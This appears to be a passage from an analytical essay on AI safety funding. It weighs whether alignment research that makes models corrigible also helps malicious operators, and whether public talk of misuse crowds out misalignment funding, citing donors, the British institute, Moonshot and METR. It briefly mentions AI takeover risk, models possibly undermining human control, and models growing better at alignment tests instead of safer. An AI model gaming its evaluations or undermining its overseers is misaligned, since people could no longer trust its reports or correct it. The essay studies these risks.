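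An aligned system's goals may match its operators' current goals and stay fixed, or they may change as the operators' goals do. Goals that change this way are safer if the danger is a system that slowly drifts away from what people want, but they also let a malicious operator carry out a long and changing plan. Safety researchers often want systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct them, but a thief can also redirect a corrigible system.

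Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some research avoids the tradeoff. *Robustness* research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs, which would protect against jailbreaks without giving anybody a new way to install goals. They acknowledge, however, that a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. They also recommend AI control methods and, above all, good governance. Slowing a race between companies, requiring outside assessments before release and checking customers' identities could reduce one danger without increasing the other.

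The argument is most convincing for methods that make a system more obedient. It is weaker for research that only detects problems, because a better test for deception would help a criminal very little. Companies also have reason to build obedient agents themselves, because customers pay for them. Funders therefore have to consider how much obedience one more grant would add beyond what the market will produce anyway, which may be very little.

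Even where the tradeoff is real, alignment research may be worth paying for. Suppose a project cut the chance of an AI takeover from 4 to 2 percent and raised the chance of catastrophic misuse from 3 to 4 percent. If the two cannot both happen, the total risk would fall from 7 to 6 percent. If the takeover risk instead fell by one point and the misuse risk rose by two, the total would rise to 8 percent. Nobody has measured either change for a real project, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion "necessarily speculative".

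Their paper also complicates the usual complaint that reducing AI danger to misuse may lead people to neglect misalignment. Someone who worries only about misalignment could fund work that helps bad actors.

### Whether public framing moves the money

Some funders supported work on misalignment early, which we would not expect if public talk about bad actors steered research funding. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to help start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which studies how to make machines pursue what people want. Pollsters were not asking about rogue AI agents at the time because hardly any AI agents existed.

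These donors could ignore public opinion more easily than a minister can, so governments are a better test of whether talking about crime crowds out work on misalignment. The British case fits that theory poorly. Only five months after the government renamed its institute, it launched the Alignment Project, the institute's largest grant programme. The government might have spent even more on alignment under the old name, but nothing about the timing suggests it.

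Ease of measurement better explains much of the attention to misuse. Moonshot could show what its filter had done by publishing two numbers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at the tests. A funder who has to justify a grant after two years can do so more easily with a hacking score.

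Outsiders also need much more help from companies to study misalignment than to study misuse. An independent tester can download Kimi K3 and measure its hacking ability without asking Moonshot. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of misalignment risk from agents used inside AI companies. It required Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part, because funding alone could not buy the access.

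The commercial explanation is less clear. A company that sells chatbots to banks has an obvious reason to stop the chatbots from helping fraudsters, and a scandal about misuse could bring stricter regulation. But banks also want agents that stay within their instructions, so research on misalignment can help sell products too. Some work on misuse also costs companies money. Amodei lists strong biological safeguards among the steps that were commercially costly for Anthropic. He was defending his company, but the claim is plausible because a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons will also block some legitimate questions from paying biologists.

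Security budgets probably explain part of the pattern. Governments were paying for defence against hackers and biological weapons long before chatbots existed, and AI misuse fits into those programmes with little change. InternetUA, citing Reuters, reports that a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that automatically find software flaws. When a company removes hacking data, security officials already understand what it is doing.

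Misuse may also simply have come first. By 2025 people were already using models for fraud, and companies were finding signs that models could help with weapons, whereas hardly any model could have done much damage on its own. In that case, Anthropic's policy would have taken effect for misuse first whatever the public thought. The events of 2026 fit this explanation. Cotra writes that after the wave of misalignment incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Their priorities seem to have changed because of what their models did, although the publicity must have added to the pressure.

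Public framing could still influence which proposals scientists write or which programmes a minister will defend, in ways that a list of grants would not show. The explanations also depend on one another. Officials may prefer misuse research because it is easier to measure, but it may be easier to measure partly because they have funded decades of work on hacking and weapons. Earlier funding for misalignment research could have produced better tests for misalignment by now, though nobody can say how much better.

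To separate these causes, researchers would need spending totals for several years, including companies' in-house spending and security contracts, with each project sorted by the work its staff did instead of its title. They would also need to find funders who changed how they talked about AI danger while the available tests stayed about the same. The renaming of the British institute comes closest to such a case because it has an exact date. If the institute published how many staff and how much money it assigned to each danger in the year before February 2025 and the year after, outsiders could at least see whether either had shifted.
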